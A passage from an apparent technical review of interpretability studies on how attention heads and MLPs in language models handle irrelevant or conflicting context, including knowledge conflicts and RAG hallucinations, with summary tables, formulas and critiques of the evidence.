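Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation, because each relation produced a different set. However, repeating the search for a single relation also produced different sets. Five further searches on capitals each found between 60 and 96 heads. For any two of these searches, 32% to 55% of the heads found by either were found by both, compared with 3% to 5% expected by chance.

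The heads found for capitals also worked to some extent on other relations. For the inside colour of fruit, switching them off raised the difference between the correct and distracting logits from 0.97 to 4.59. Switching off the heads found for that relation raised it to 11.16.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested such transfer between 19 kinds of relation, which they call subtypes and group into four families:

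| Family | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Association | Country and capital, profession and workplace, sport and equipment, task and tool |
| Attribute | Color, shape, material, temperature, size |
| Part and whole | Component and object, member and collection, portion and whole, material and object, body part and body |
| Taxonomy | Kinds of animal, plant, artifact, food and vehicle |

A typical prompt was "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first statement is true, but "Tokyo" is the wrong completion for the second. Unlike the experiment with random words, this one does not separate entrainment from induction, because the repeated wording can trigger induction heads.

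Zheng and Shi's margin *M* is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the distracting one. If *D* is the amount by which the distracting statement lowers the margin, the recovery from zeroing a set of heads is

$$R = \frac{M(\text{distracted, heads zeroed}) - M(\text{distracted})}{D}$$

They kept only prompts where the model preferred the correct answer without the distracting statement and *D* was at least 0.5. This left 1,722 of 2,280 test cases.

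For each subtype, they searched for a set of 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on all subtypes. Some subtypes are easier to recover than others, so they subtracted the average recovery of all the sets on a subtype from each set's recovery on it. A value of zero means average recovery for that subtype.

| Heads tested on | Recovery relative to average | Gain in margin |
|---|---|---|
| The same subtype | +0.512 | 4.72 |
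| Another subtype in the same family | +0.069 | 3.16 |
| A subtype in a different family | −0.054 | 2.80 |

Despite the negative value, heads from a different family still raised the margin by 2.80, or 59% of the gain on their own subtype. Staying within a family gave a small advantage of 0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.236). Much of the effect is therefore shared across relations, although each set of heads works best on the subtype the search selected it for.

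Searching on a mixture of all subtypes gave one shared set of 80 heads. Its average recovery was 1.464, slightly higher than the 1.404 for sets tailored to each subtype. Zeroing random heads gave a recovery slightly below zero.

The set of 80 shared heads had an average of about 33 heads in common with each subtype's set, compared with about six expected by chance. Of the 80, 75 also appeared in at least one subtype's set, but this is weaker evidence, since about 63 would do so if the 19 searches had each picked 80 heads at random. Liu and Chu had already found shared heads by a different method, keeping those that at least 8 of 16 relation-specific masks switched off. These made up 2% to 4% of a model's heads.

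Removing the shared heads also did less damage than removing the heads for capitals. On other relations, without distracting text, the model ranked the correct answer among its top three tokens 82.9% of the time. This rose to 84.1% without the shared heads but fell to 72.2% without the heads for capitals. On questions about which constellation a star belongs to, removing the heads for capitals lowered the figure from 85.6% to 41.7%. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also selects heads the model needs to recall facts.

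Without the shared heads, the model did somewhat worse on tests that required it to use mappings given in the prompt. The correct answer was among its top ten tokens in 61.0% of cases, down from 66.9%, although top-token accuracy did not change.

### Why recovery above 1 is not a percentage

A recovery of 1.464 means that zeroing the shared heads has some effect besides reducing the distraction, so it can't be read as the share of the distraction that those heads cause. Suppose the margin is 6 without distracting text and 2 with it, so *D* = 4. If zeroing some heads raises the distracted margin to 8, recovery is (8 − 2)/4 = 1.5. At most 4 points of this 6-point rise can come from undoing the distraction. At least 2 must come from another effect of zeroing the heads, such as more support for the correct answer whether or not there is distracting text.

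Zheng and Shi's results suggest this happened. They list a "clean harm" of −0.990 for the shared set, which seems to mean that zeroing the set also raised the margin by about one point without distracting text. Subtracting that rise from the gain of 4.90 with distracting text leaves 3.91, close to the average loss of 3.86. Cases with a small *D* can also inflate the average recovery, since a gain of 2 counts as a recovery of 4 when *D* is 0.5.

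In a gentler test, Zheng and Shi kept the distracting text but replaced the shared heads' outputs at the final position with those from a run without it. This recovered 60.4% of the lost margin in 100 cases. The result is a better estimate than zeroing gives of how much of the distraction reaches the answer through these heads. Zeroing also affected the heads at every position, not just the final one.

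### Lost support for the correct answer

Entrainment raises the distracting word's logit but doesn't explain why irrelevant text lowers the correct answer's logit. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues investigated this drop in five models by comparing a question alone with the same question preceded by other text (a prefix).

They first measured how much copying depends on a cue. In induction patterns of the form "A B … A", they replaced the first A with another token, which removed the cue for copying B but left B in place. Ten copying heads per model kept between 7% and 26% of their direct support for B, while induction heads kept at most 4%. Most of the copying by the copying heads therefore depended on the cue, but some of it did not.

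These copying heads account for little of the drop in the correct answer's logit. When the researchers stopped eight of them from attending to an irrelevant prefix, that logit hardly changed in four models and rose by about 0.1 in Pythia-6.9B.

The researchers next intervened on all attention heads in the middle third of the layers. At the final position, they replaced the heads' outputs with those from a run without the prefix. This recovered much of the lost logit in most models, but it also removed much of the gain from a helpful prefix:

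| Model | Loss recovered, short irrelevant prefix | Loss recovered, long irrelevant prefix | Benefit of helpful prefix removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 54% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 60% | 58% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90% | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-2 XL | 41% | 53% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No loss | −6% | 33% |

Replacing all the attention outputs of the middle layers removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of helpful text in four models and 33% in Qwen. These layers therefore carry both helpful and harmful effects of the prefix, and the intervention does not separate the two.

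Blocking the same heads' attention from the final position to the prefix raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17. Much of the prefix's influence must therefore reach these heads by other routes, such as through the question's tokens, which can attend to the prefix in earlier layers.

### Intrusion heads

To find a smaller target, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an intrusion score:

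$$\text{intrusion score} = \text{average of } a \times \max(0,\; d_{\text{without}} - d_{\text{with}})$$

Here *a* is the head's total attention from the final position to the irrelevant prefix. The other two terms are the head's direct contributions to the correct answer's logit, first without the prefix and then with it. A head whose contribution does not fall scores zero. If a head gives the prefix 40% of its attention and its contribution falls from 1.5 to 1.0, it scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

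They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. The score selects heads that support the correct answer less when the prefix is present, so this loss of support is not itself a finding. To see where it comes from, the researchers split each head's output *o* into two parts:

$$o = P + U$$

*P* is the part of the head's output that comes from the prefix, and *U* is the part that comes from all other positions, mainly the question. When "Computers are useful" precedes "The capital of Germany is", *P* promotes words such as "Computers" but has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". "Berlin" loses support mainly because *U* contributes less to it.

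This was clearest in GPT-2 XL, where the selected heads' direct support for the correct answer fell by 2.95. Only 0.04 of this drop came from *P*, while support from the words for the question's subject and relation fell by 2.49 in total. The same measure fell by only 0.06 in Llama and 0.07 in Mistral, although these scores are hard to compare between models.

A prefix can weaken *U* by taking attention away from the question. In GPT-2 XL, the prefix gained 0.25 of the heads' attention, while the relation words lost 0.09. In Llama, the prefix gained 0.09, but almost all of that had previously gone to the first token of the input, so the question lost little. The question's representations may also have changed.

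Much of the lost support for the correct answer may come from putting any text before the question, whatever its content. When the researchers compared irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same length, the heads still promoted the distracting words more with the irrelevant text, but much of the difference in support for the correct answer disappeared. When the comparison controlled for word frequency, the top 20 intrusion heads in four of the five models supported the correct answer slightly more with the irrelevant text than with the filler.

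### Masking the prefix

Deleting an intrusion head would also delete its useful contribution from the question. Kukreja and colleagues instead used attention masking to stop the heads from reading the prefix at the final position. If the head's inputs stay the same, its output changes by

$$o_{\text{masked}} - o = -P + \frac{a}{1-a}\,U$$

Suppose *a* = 0.4. Before masking, the other positions receive 60% of the attention. Afterwards they receive all of it, so their weights grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67. The factor in the formula is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, so the mask removes *P* and increases *U* by 67%.

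If *P* adds 2 to the logit of "Computers" and *U* adds 1.2 to that of "Berlin", the mask has these effects:

| Token | Head's contribution before masking | Change | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Computers" | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| "Berlin" | 1.2 | +0.8 | 2.0 |

The researchers selected about ten heads per model using a factual recall task, excluding heads that also ranked high for retrieving answers from helpful text. They tested masking the selected heads on four other tasks, in models with roughly seven or eight billion parameters. In each task, they added distracting text to a question and measured how much of the lost accuracy masking recovered. For comparison, they replaced the entire state at the final position with the state from a run without the distracting text.

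| Task | Distracting text | Recovered by the ten-head mask | Recovered by the full-state patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC, mathematics | Irrelevant quantities | 57.3% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC, mathematics | One irrelevant sentence | 58.5% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | Paragraphs that do not support the answer | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA, biomedical questions | Irrelevant abstracts | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| Average | | 56.9% | 97.6% |

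The paper also reports a 45.3% recovery for PubMedQA when it counts only conditions with results for every intervention. Using that figure would lower the mask's average to about 52%. Masking the top 20 heads, including some that also retrieve answers, recovered only 30.5%. This suggests some intrusion heads help the model read useful text.

On HotpotQA, the mask left Llama's accuracy at 44% with four added paragraphs, but raised it from 22% to 56% with six and from 18% to 47% with eight. The accuracies without a mask are all even percentages, which suggests about 50 questions per condition, so chance could explain some of the variation in the gains.

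It is also unclear why the mask works so well on these tasks. On the factual prompts, a ten-head mask in Llama raised the correct answer's logit by only 0.009 with a short irrelevant prefix and 0.015 with a long one, in each case less than 1% of the drop that the prefix caused. The mask could help more on longer answers because it acts at every generated token, but the researchers did not test this.

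The full-state patch needs a clean run without the distracting text, and anyone who can do that run can use its answer directly. The patch also acts with only two layers left in these models, when the final state already largely determines the next token. High recovery is therefore expected and is weak evidence of where the distraction arises. Recovery on GSM-IC exceeds 100% because the patched models sometimes did better than the clean run.

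### Comparing the groups of heads

In Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 strongest intrusion heads include none of the 36 entrainment heads for capitals. This is weak evidence that the groups are separate, because two random groups of these sizes would share no heads about half the time. Five of the top 100 intrusion heads are entrainment heads, compared with 3.5 expected by chance. The groups differ more clearly in depth, as 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with three of the 36 entrainment heads.

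The researchers also tested whether copied words direct the intrusion heads' attention. They replaced what the copying heads contributed to the intrusion heads' queries with the values from a run without the prefix. The correct answer's log probability changed by at most 0.005, so the intrusion heads seem to read the prefix without help from the copying heads.

Kukreja and colleagues identified retrieval heads by ranking heads on how much they attended to the answer in a helpful prefix and how much they then promoted it. In each model, only three to six of the top 20 retrieval heads were also among the top 20 intrusion heads, but chance alone would give less than one.

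Masking the two groups also had different effects. After removing the shared heads from both groups, the researchers stopped each group in turn from reading a helpful prefix. In Llama, masking the intrusion heads lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.056, while masking the retrieval heads lowered it by 0.494. In Pythia, masking the intrusion heads lowered it slightly more than masking the retrieval heads did (0.108 compared with 0.068). In Qwen, masking lowered the correct answer's logit even when the prefix was irrelevant.

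Real search systems often return helpful and irrelevant passages together. When the prefix contained both, masking all of it from a set of intrusion heads made the correct answer less probable in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Kukreja and colleagues acknowledge that the mask "does not determine relevance" and that someone must specify which positions to block, so a retrieval system would need a separate way to identify the irrelevant passages.

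## How retrieved text competes with memorised facts

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when a passage contradicts a fact the model has memorised. In the standard experiment, the model reads a false passage such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then the question "What is the capital of France?" Copying supports "Rome" with strength *c*, and memory supports "Paris" with strength *m*.

A relevance check would accept such a passage, so most conflict experiments show how *c* and *m* compete but not whether the model first adjusts *c* to the passage's relevance.

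### The first searches for opposing heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) found in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* that larger models tend to answer with a country's memorised capital rather than a different one given in the prompt. They then used direct logit attribution to look for attention heads that consistently promote one answer or the other.

Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, did the same in GPT-2 small. Several heads, including L10H0, strongly promoted the false answer from the text. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, favoured the true answer by attending mainly to the false answer and lowering its logit. Ablating both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

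L10H7 is the suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied, and it could suppress a correct answer just as well as a wrong one, so this effect only resembles a check that blocks bad passages. The effect was also too weak to matter in most cases, since the model gave the true answer only about 4% of the time even with both heads intact.

L10H0 can promote a false answer from the context or help the model recall a true one from memory. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examined how GPT-2 small recalls a country's capital. In this task, L10H0 attends to the country's name and carries it to the final position, where the model needs it to recall the capital. The head apparently copies the word it attends to in both experiments, and its weights don't convert countries into capitals.

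### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed a clearer division in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They kept only questions that a model could answer from memory, put a false passage before each one, and traced how information reached the final position in GPT-2 XL.

Researchers blocked attention from the final position to different parts of the input. The relation words in the question ("capital") mattered first, followed by the question's subject ("France"). The words of the passage mattered in the middle and late layers. When the passage falsely gave Rome as the capital of France but the model still answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, while blocking attention to "France" in the passage made "Paris" less probable. The passage's mention of France therefore helped the model recall the fact that the passage contradicted.

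In a variation, the model read both "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome". It chose the answer that agreed with its memory 97.6% of the time, and it now copied this answer from the text instead of recalling it from the subject. Jin and colleagues infer that attention contains a mechanism that distinguishes between the two sources and selects one. Simply adding the contributions of copying and memory would produce the same preference, because both support "Paris" but only copying supports "Rome".

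To find the heads involved, they used path patching to give one head at a time its output from a second text, in which a placeholder replaces "Rome". The head's score is

$$S_{\text{context}} = \big[P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{original}} - \big[P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{head replaced}}$$

If replacing the head reduces the difference between the two probabilities from 0.4 to 0.1, the score is 0.3. A positive score means the head supports the passage's answer, and a negative score means it works against that answer. A similar score measures support for the memorised answer. Jin and colleagues call heads that support the passage's answer "context heads" and those that support the memorised answer "memory heads". Both kinds are mostly in the middle and late layers.

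Because the placeholder leaves the passage on topic, this score would miss a component that registers relevance.

### Pruning one side

Jin and colleagues then set the outputs of selected heads to zero. To favour the passage, they removed the heads with the most negative context scores, and to favour memory, those with the most negative memory scores. They chose the heads using only questions about capitals, then tested the models on other relations as well. These are the percentages of answers that came from memory or from the passage:

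| Model | Heads removed | Capitals: memory | Capitals: passage | Continents: memory | Continents: passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 59.2 | 40.8 | 41.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | To favour memory | 97.9 | 0.6 | 53.1 | 38.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | To favour the passage | 27.5 | 68.9 | 27.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 46.3 | 53.7 | 30.9 | 69.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | To favour memory | 98.1 | 1.2 | 90.5 | 8.8 |
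| Llama-2-7B | To favour the passage | 1.6 | 97.4 | 0.5 | 99.4 |

Across eight models, pruning could raise either the average share of memorised capitals, from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the average share copied from the passage, from 50.3% to 88.8%. Instructions were much less reliable. When the researchers told GPT-2 XL to rely on its memory, its share of memorised capitals fell from 59.2% to 12.5%.

The heads found for capitals also worked for continents, although much better in Llama than in GPT-2 XL. This suggests that many of them are not specific to one relation.

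These results don't require a component that chooses between memory and the retrieved text. If either *m* (memory) or *c* (copying) is close to zero, the other determines the answer even when it is weak. Pruning shows that an experimenter can weaken one side without destroying the other, which would also be possible if the two simply competed.

Jin and colleagues also tested pruning on 1,000 items from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved passages, at least one of which was relevant. This test is closer to ordinary retrieval. Removing heads that worked against the context improved recall, which measures whether the response contains the correct answer, by an average of 6.2%. But recall doesn't measure whether the pruned models also copied more from the irrelevant passages, and the researchers leave contexts with irrelevant information to future work. They also warn that memory and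 context heads may have other functions that pruning would damage.

### In-context heads and parametric heads

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, drew a similar division in newer models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using longer and more varied texts. They measured each head's contribution with AttnLRP, a method that starts from the logit of an answer and distributes it backwards through the layers. One backward pass scores every head, whereas patching needs a separate run for each one. (The method's full name includes the word "relevance", but there it means contribution to the output, not whether a passage bears on a question.)

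For each head *h*, the researchers add up the positive contributions to the answer *y* over all positions *i* and all numbers *k* in the head's output:

$$R_h(y) = \sum_i \sum_k \max(0,\ r_{i,k})$$

They calculate this score in two settings. With a counterfactual passage, they explain the false answer that the model copies. Without a passage, they explain the true answer that it recalls. The difference between the averages is

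$$D_h = \text{average } R_h(\text{false answer, with passage}) - \text{average } R_h(\text{true answer, without passage})$$

They call the 100 heads with the highest values in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest values parametric heads. Every model has 100 highest and 100 lowest values, so the ranking alone does not show that two distinct groups exist. The method also counts only positive contributions, so it misses the support a head gives by lowering a rival's logit, as L10H7 does.

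The ablations provide better evidence. The researchers chose the heads using NQ-Swap, a version of Natural Questions whose passages contain false answers, and also tested them on TriviaQA. In Llama, removing 20 heads from the group expected to matter in each setting reduced recall by 14% to 64%, and removing 100 reduced it by 44% to 69%. Removing random heads had almost no effect. Removing 20 in-context heads reduced recall about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' attention-based method.

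The two groups of heads were not fully independent, however. Removing parametric heads hardly affected answers that came from a passage, and slightly increased copying from counterfactual passages. But removing in-context heads noticeably reduced accuracy even when there was no passage to copy from. Kahardipraja and colleagues attribute this to the fact that some in-context heads process the question.

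### Task heads and retrieval heads

To separate these roles, the researchers traced each head's contribution back to the tokens it attends to. A head that draws mainly on the question is a task head, and one that draws mainly on the answer in the passage is a retrieval head. They selected the top 40 heads of each type. Contributions from the question peaked in the middle layers and those from the answer peaked in later layers, which matches the order Jin and colleagues found.

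They tested these roles by transferring head outputs between prompts or changing attention:

- For task heads, they recorded outputs on a question such as where a person studied, then inserted them while the model read another person's biography with no question after it. The model responded as if someone had asked the question.
- For parametric heads, they recorded outputs on an unfinished statement such as "Albert Einstein was born on", then inserted them into a question about the occupation of Mike Tyson. In one example, the model answered "physicist".
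- For retrieval heads, they hid the title of a poem in a biography and forced the heads to attend to it. The model then copied the title.

| Heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Recall with the selected heads | Recall with random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 94.75 | 18.00 |
| Parametric | 38.84 | 6.68 |
| Retrieval | 93.45 | 15.94 |

In the Einstein example, the model answered a question about his occupation using inserted output from a statement about his birth, which suggests that parametric heads can carry several facts about a person. The lower score for parametric heads means that such transfers often failed, perhaps because MLPs supply part of the knowledge. Kahardipraja and colleagues did not study how the heads interact with MLPs.

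In the test of retrieval heads, the experimenters set the heads' attention, so the result confirms what these heads write but not what determines where they attend. Task heads carry information about the question, which later retrieval heads could use to find a matching passage. Path patching from task heads to the queries of retrieval heads would test this. If the connection exists, it could provide a soft check on relevance.

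### Tracing an answer to its source

Kahardipraja and colleagues also used retrieval heads to determine whether an answer came from the passage. They applied the logit lens to each head's output to measure how strongly the head promotes the answer's first token, *t*. A linear probe then combines these scores *s* with learned weights *w*:

$$\text{evidence of copying} = \sum_h w_h\, s_h(t)$$

To locate the source, they multiply each head's attention by the same weight and score, sum the results, and select the position with the highest total. They compare this with a full AttnLRP calculation, which needs an extra backward pass.

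| Model | Copied or recalled (ROC AUC) | Source found from attention | Source found with AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 94% | 84% | 96% |

ROC AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen copied answer higher than a randomly chosen recalled one, so guessing would give 50%. For the question "Where does llama originate from?", the probe classified "South America" as recalled and "Meta", the company that makes the Llama models, as copied from the text.

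In *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025), a classifier identified contextually relevant tokens from attention distributions alone with over 97% accuracy. The paper's method then uses attention to help keep the model's output faithful to the retrieved text.

These classifiers help a user see what a model took from its context. But they use the output or attention of heads that have already selected something, so they don't explain why the heads selected it. If a model copied "Milan" from a sentence in its context, the probe should classify the answer as copied whether the sentence was about Italy or Sweden.

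### A direction that controls which source the model uses

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) looks for a component that determines whether a model answers from the retrieved text or from memorised facts. It argues that earlier interventions on attention heads, by Yu and colleagues and by Ortu and colleagues, gave only limited control in both directions, and that searching for heads that promote each answer doesn't show what determines which one the model gives.

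One experiment added an instruction to the usual conflict between the context and a memorised fact. The prompt contains "The capital of France is London", followed by either "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context", and then the question. A model passes only if it answers "Paris" with the first instruction and "London" with the second. After fine-tuning on this task, instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 passed in 85% to 95% of cases.

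Minder and colleagues assume that a successful model must recall one answer, extract the other from the text, and choose between them, in any order. They looked for each step with a different pair of prompts:

| Step | What the prompts share | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a source | The passage and the question | "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context" |
| Recalling an answer | The passage and "Ignore the context" | A question about France or about Italy |
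| Extracting an answer | The question and "Only listen to the context" | A passage that names London or Rome |

They patched only the attention outputs at the final position. Even so, a model with 32 layers has about 4.3 billion possible sets of layers to patch, so their algorithm builds up one set step by step. It first finds a continuous range of layers where patching makes the desired answer readable from the intermediate states, then looks for later layers that suppress this answer and patches those too.

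Within a single layer of each model, they then found a direction that encodes which source the model follows. An intervention on one direction changes one component of a state *x* and preserves the rest:

$$x' = x + (k - x\cdot u)\,u$$

Here *u* is a unit vector that gives the direction, and *k* is the value the experimenter chooses along it. For example, if *x* is (3, 5), *u* is (1, 0) and *k* is −2, the new state is (−2, 5). One value of *k* makes the model answer from the passage and another makes it answer from memory. The models that did best on the task also separated the two cases most clearly along this direction.

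The direction found in a fine-tuned model also worked in the base model and the ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same family, even with no instruction in the prompt about which source to use, so at least part of the effect was present before fine-tuning.

Changing one internal value can make a model switch sources, which is the strongest evidence so far for something like the factor *g* in the rule *g* × *c* > *m*. This result is also consistent with some heads supplying the passage's answer, others supplying the memorised one, and a separate signal selecting between them.

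But in these experiments the signal depends on an instruction, not on the passage's relevance. Both prompts in a pair contain the same on-topic passage, so relevance can't explain why the model follows the passage in one case and ignores it in the other. A model that uses this direction to follow instructions may not use it to reject irrelevant text.

The transfer to base models similarly shows that later layers respond when an experimenter changes the value along the direction, but not that the model changes it on its own when it reads different passages. To test this, an experimenter could omit the instruction and record the value for the question about Sweden with each of two passages, one that calls Milan the capital of Sweden and one that calls it the capital of Italy. If the passage about Italy shifted the value towards memory, and reversing that shift increased copying, the direction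 would be part of a relevance check.

### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, question whether attention heads have fixed roles. They tested Gemma-2b on capital cities with no conflict, with one false sentence, and with a paragraph of coherent evidence for the false answer.

They first zeroed the attention output, the MLP output, or both in each layer and measured the probability of the true answer. Removing almost any component lowered this probability when there was no conflict, but raised it when the prompt included a false paragraph. The results were mixed with a false sentence. Only six of the 26 attention modules and one of the 26 MLPs raised the true answer's probability in all three conditions when removed.

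The researchers then selected the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a single sentence. Two of these heads had the opposite effect when the model read a paragraph:

| Head removed | One sentence: change for the false answer | One sentence: change for the true answer | Paragraph: change for the false answer | Paragraph: change for the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
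| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

The paper calls these "context heads" because removing them helps the context's answer. Under Jin and colleagues' definition, they would be memory heads in the single-sentence condition, and the last two would become context heads in the paragraph condition, where their effects reverse.

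Li and colleagues conclude that influential attention heads contribute both to using the context and to recalling memorised facts, and that the balance depends on the input. They call this superposition. They also analyse a simplified model mathematically and show that ordinary training can produce such heads.

General damage to the model could produce much of the pattern across layers, which would be a simpler explanation for some of the evidence. With a false paragraph, the true answer has a probability of only 0.03, so it has far more room to rise than to fall. Without a conflict, a model that has memorised the answer gives it a high probability, which damage will usually lower. Changes in logits would be easier to compare than changes in probability.

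The reversals of individual heads are harder to explain by damage alone, because the other two heads in the table did not reverse. But a head's effect can change even if it keeps doing the same thing. For example, L10H0 in GPT-2 small can help either side by copying the word it attends to. Zeroing a head also changes the input to every later component, so part of the measured effect may come from those components.

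Removing many heads together can help less than removing a few. The researchers ranked heads whose removal one at a time consistently favoured the true answer, then removed several together in the false-paragraph condition. The probability of the true answer rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one head removed and 0.24 with three, but fell back to 0.14 with ten. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, so removing a later head may no longer help, even if it helps in the intact model.

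Their method for controlling a model, JuICE, tries to avoid this by running the model twice:

1. Using a few examples of each kind of conflict, the experimenter selects about five heads whose outputs never work against the desired answer when scaled up, and a similar set for scaling down.
2. In the first run, the experimenter saves the outputs of these heads.
3. In the second run, the experimenter adds scaled copies of the saved outputs to the same heads.

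The saved outputs come from the unmodified model, so earlier interventions have not distorted them. Across six models, JuICE did better than pruning and other methods in most cases. It could reverse most answers even after a persuasive false paragraph.

A label such as "memory head" describes a head's effect on a certain kind of input and may not apply to other kinds, so the division of labour between heads may not be clean. The results don't show that heads judge relevance, because the sentence and the paragraph were both on topic. They differed in length and in how much they supported the false answer, so the model may have had more to copy from one than from the other.

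Longer text doesn't always favour copying. When Jin and colleagues had another language model rewrite their false sentences as documents, Llama-2-7B gave the memorised capital in 95.5% of cases, compared with 46.3% for the single sentences. These documents restated the false claims, whereas Li and colleagues' paragraphs gave persuasive evidence for theirs. How a text presents a claim seems to matter, but the two studies also used different models.

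### When the passage is correct

In the conflicts described so far, the passage was false and the memorised fact was true. Retrieval systems more often aim to supply an accurate passage that corrects or completes what the model has memorised. Even with an accurate passage, a model may write something that the passage contradicts or does not support. Sun and colleagues call these errors RAG hallucinations and studied them in Llama-2-7B-chat using RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions of data in which people marked the unsupported parts.

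They defined two scores. The external context score estimates how much a head's reading of the passage agrees with what the model writes. For each generated token, they take the 10% of context tokens to which the head attends most and average the last-layer states of those tokens. If this average is *e* and the last-layer state at the current position is *x*, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

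$$E = \frac{e \cdot x}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

A score near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The researchers average the score over the whole response.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much an MLP changes the model's prediction. The researchers apply the logit lens to the state before and after the MLP and calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions:

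$$K = \text{JSD}\big(q(x^{\text{mid}}),\ q(x^{\text{new}})\big)$$

Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher average context scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. The difference tended to be larger in heads with higher copying scores (correlation 0.41), which estimate from the weights whether a head promotes the tokens it reads. Copying scores also correlated at 0.46 with how well a head's context score predicted truthfulness. MLPs in the later layers had higher parametric scores in hallucinated responses.

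The figure of 1,006 heads is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the heads' scores use the same final state *x* and differ only in which tokens of the passage enter the average *e*. If a response departs from the passage, its states will probably resemble the passage's less, whichever tokens a head selects. The score may then fall in nearly every head because the output is wrong, even if few heads contributed to the error. The correlations with copying are also moderate, since a correlation of 0.46 corresponds to about 21% of the variation.

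The parametric score is equally indirect. It would be high whether an MLP changed the prediction by adding a memorised fact or by strengthening a word that attention had just copied from the passage.

### Interventions and corrections

To test for causation, Sun and colleagues intervened while the model processed truthful responses. They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers, so that the heads no longer read from meaningful positions. In a separate test, they took the five MLPs whose scores were most closely related to hallucination and multiplied their output by ten. Each change lowered the probability of the truthful responses more than the same change to nearby heads or MLPs did.

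These controls make it unlikely that just any disturbance in the same layers would do as much damage. The result shows that the copying heads help produce truthful text and that the selected MLPs can override it when amplified. Ordinary hallucinations may arise differently, because an MLP never becomes ten times stronger in normal use.

The researchers used the same two scores to detect hallucinations. They added up the parametric scores of selected MLPs and subtracted the context scores of selected copying heads, each with a fitted weight. For Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, a version that compares whole chunks of text reached an AUC of 0.746, slightly above the 0.729 of the best competing method. On a second dataset, it reached 0.795, compared with 0.711.

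They also used the detector to correct the model as it writes. When a token's score passes a threshold, the method strengthens the copying heads and weakens the selected MLPs. With GPT-4o as the judge, the corrected responses contained fewer hallucinations. This correction raises *c* and lowers *m* whatever the passage is about. It suits RAGTruth because Sun and colleagues selected for accurate and relevant passages, but with an irrelevant passage it could promote the wrong text.

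Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, found that responses on RAGTruth that copied more from the passage contained fewer unsupported claims, so they trained a model to prefer responses that copy heavily. They suggest that copying leads the model to genuinely believe the context. A simpler explanation for the correlation is that a response made mostly of the passage's own words has less room for unsupported claims.

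### Whether the model loses what it has read

Sun and colleagues argue that most hallucinations occur after the heads have read the right text, since attention had reached it in 77.5% of the cases they examined. To get this figure, they split each passage into chunks and selected the chunk that received the highest average attention while the model wrote the unsupported words. GPT-4o then judged whether that chunk could be evidence of a conflict with the response.

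The model could have extracted the right information in fewer than 77.5% of cases, because the test has a generous standard for correct reading. A chunk may contain several facts, so attention to it doesn't show that a head read the word the answer needed. The judge also received the marked error and the reason for it, which may have made a connection easier to see.

Even if a head did extract the right word, the model could have "lost" it in two ways. Suppose a passage correctly says that a shop closes at six, but the model writes "five". A copying head may have raised the logit of "six" by 2 before a suppression head lowered it by 2, removing the copied information. Or the support for "six" may have remained in the residual stream, but the MLPs raised the logit of "five" by 3, giving it more support than "six".

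The external context score can't distinguish these cases, because it compares final states and doesn't track the copied word through the layers. Direct logit attribution could distinguish them at the token where the error begins, by showing which components raised the logit of "six", which lowered it and which raised the logit of "five". Neither result would by itself be evidence of a relevance decision. The experimenter would also have to show that the suppression, or the strength of the MLPs, changes when the same word appears in a passage irrelevant to the question.

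## Checking that a component does what is claimed

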